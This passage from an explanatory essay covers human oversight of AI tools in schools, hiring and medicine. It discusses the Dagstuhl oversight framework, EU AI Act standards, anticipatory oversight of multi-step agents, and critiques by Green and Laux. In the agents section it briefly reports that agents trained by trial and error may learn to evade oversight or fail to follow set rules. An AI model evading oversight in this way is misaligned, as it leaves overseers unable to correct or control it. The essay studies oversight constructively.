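Requiring both overseers to agree before overriding an output produces the fewest errors. It takes less work than it may seem, because the second overseer needs to see only the 130 or so outputs that the first wants to override. When a missed error does far more harm than a needless override, as in cancer screening, it can make sense to let either reader flag a case and then have them discuss it.

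In practice, two people's mistakes are always somewhat related, and more so if both have seen the machine's answer. The benefits in the table are therefore an upper limit, unless the second overseer judges the case without knowing what the machine or her colleague concluded. Two overseers may also each assume that the other is paying attention. And a recruiter who must persuade a colleague only when she disagrees with the tool has one more reason to agree with it.

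### Dividing oversight into layers

All these measures start from the person who reviews individual outputs, whereas the framework by Gaube and colleagues starts from the organisation. It came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers tried to agree on what human oversight is.

They define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this definition, an employer that appoints an overseer, however well qualified, has not achieved oversight if the appointment changes nothing for the people affected.

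The framework has three grades of effectiveness:

- *Handover*: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. A teacher marks by hand when the tool cannot read a pupil's writing.
- *Error detection*: a person recognises inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
- *Synergy*: a person overrides wrong outputs and leaves correct ones alone, up to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

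The overseer who catches 70% of errors and overrides 10% of correct outputs can clearly detect errors. But with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, she more than doubles the number of errors, which is far from synergy. A school that promises parents "human oversight" should know whether it means error detection or synergy.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. *Real-time* oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic* oversight examines many outputs, often over days or weeks, and changes the system or how people use it. *Compliance* oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Information passes between the layers, and one person can work in more than one.

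In their hiring example, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound and unfamiliar accents cause transcription errors, which can lower an applicant's score. The hiring manager receives a warning when an applicant's transcript looks unreliable and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores across groups of applicants, and a compliance officer decides whether a difference is unfair. The technician and the compliance officer can each stop the system.

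### What would leave the teacher's desk

A school with an essay-marking tool could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a pupil's mark before it counts, and report odd marks | Subject teacher | Real-time |
| Re-mark a random sample, plant errors and measure hit rates | Exams officer and head of department | Systemic |
| Compare marks across classes and groups of pupils | Exams officer, with a statistician at the school authority | Systemic |
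| Find and repair the cause of a fault | Supplier | Systemic |
| Choose the standard of fairness, suspend the tool and notify the authorities | Head, with the school authority's lawyer | Compliance |

The teacher keeps the task she is best placed to do, because she has the essay in front of her and knows the pupil. She no longer has to find out whether the tool is biased, which can require data on hundreds of pupils in each group. Small schools would have to pool their results through a regional authority.

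Under the AI Act, each of these overseers would need competence, training, authority and support for their part of the work, and the school would remain responsible for the whole. In a one-doctor practice, one person has to handle every layer of oversight unless the manufacturer or a professional body takes on some of the monitoring.

The framework is a proposal that was tested on paper, using a template filled in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The test did not measure whether organisations that use the framework prevent more harm. It did reveal a weakness in the hiring case, where two people had formal responsibility for oversight and each might have left it to the other. If a school adds layers of oversight without writing down who acts on a warning, several people could know about a fault without any of them stopping the tool.

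### What the European standard adds

In January 2026, the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). The Serbian catalogue entry mentioned earlier lists transparency and human oversight under 18229-3, so the standards bodies appear to have split the draft since then.

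Covering the three subjects together makes sense because the people in the systemic layer depend on logs. Without a record of what the tool proposed and what the teacher decided, nobody can calculate an override rate, let alone a hit rate. The draft was still confidential in early 2026, so Nannini and colleagues described only its scope. The standards bodies were aiming to finish it by the end of that year.

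For overseers, it matters whether the standard will make providers test how well people perform. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, drew on existing standards, audit manuals and research to list ways of checking each of the Act's requirements. For human oversight they list seven checks, including whether an operator can take manual control and whether the system keeps an audit trail. They classify all seven as controls on processes or product features, not as empirical tests, so a tool could pass them all even if no teacher had ever caught one of its mistakes. Their checks for technical robustness do include stress tests and simulated attacks.

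### Overseeing agents that act in many steps

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out step by step, using other software. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. They class these agents as high-risk, although the Act has no separate category for agents.

Reviewing every step soon becomes impractical. If an agent takes 30 steps per application, a recruiter with 200 applicants would have to approve 6,000 steps. Checking only the final ranking is not enough either, because a small early mistake can affect every later step. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, only about 74% of applications get through all 30 steps without an error.

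*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. The overseer first sets rules, limits, priorities and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. After the agent has acted, she inspects its logs and recorded reasons, then revises the rules for the next round. For example, she might forbid the recruitment agent from sending any rejection without a person's approval and require it to refer any applicant whose qualifications it cannot identify to a person.

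The layers in the Dagstuhl framework still apply to such a system, but real-time oversight happens at only a few points, ideally just before actions that are hard to undo. Gaube and colleagues themselves say that real-time oversight of agents may be infeasible and that agents may need guardrails set in advance. Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act.

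However, this arrangement requires a new skill from the overseer. A recruiter who is good at recognising a misjudged CV may not be good at foreseeing how an agent could misjudge thousands. Baum and colleagues list several ways the arrangement can fail: the overseer may set the wrong rules, the system may translate them badly, the agent may not follow them, or the overseer may miss the problem when she inspects the results. Nannini and colleagues add that agents trained by trial and error may learn to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

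### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), objects to relying on overseers at all, because he argues that people are largely unable to do what oversight policies expect of them. He adds that these policies cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets the organisations that adopt them shift the blame to frontline staff. Green would require a public body to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight.

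Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer to appoint a competent overseer and support her, but not to prove that she catches errors. The experiments on recruiters, doctors and teachers give Green's first point considerable support. The checks that Buscemi and colleagues collected suggest that an auditor might never ask for such proof.

Johann Laux proposes a different remedy in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Democracies make officials give reasons, divide their powers and let others review their decisions, because they do not assume that officials are wise and honest. Laux would treat overseers the same way and design institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail. In a school, a second teacher could review disputed marks, the school could publish how often the tool and its overseers were wrong, and pupils could appeal to someone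 who had no part in the marking. An employer could combine Green's remedy, which puts the burden of proof on the organisation before it adopts a system, with Laux's checks on the overseer once the system is in use.

Imperfect review still catches some harm, which is the obvious reply to Green. The teacher in Lowell found a pupil's zero that should have been a six, and call screeners in Allegheny County investigated many families whose risk the software had underestimated. Without these reviewers, those errors would have remained. This is a good reason to keep an overseer where a system is already in use, if she corrects more harm than she adds. It does not answer Green's complaint about adoption, because an overseer who only sometimes succeeds is not enough for a system that is acceptable only with effective oversight.

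Requiring proof could also delay a tool that would improve on what staff achieve without it, as the Swedish screening software did by helping radiologists find more cancers. A tool should be judged against how well the school or hospital does now, not against perfection. The proof need not be expensive. A school could run the marking tool on 1,000 of last year's essays, have teachers review its marks and compare the results with carefully agreed marks before any pupil's grade depended on the tool. If the tool marked 50 essays wrongly, the school could estimate the share of errors its teachers catch to within about 13 percentage points.
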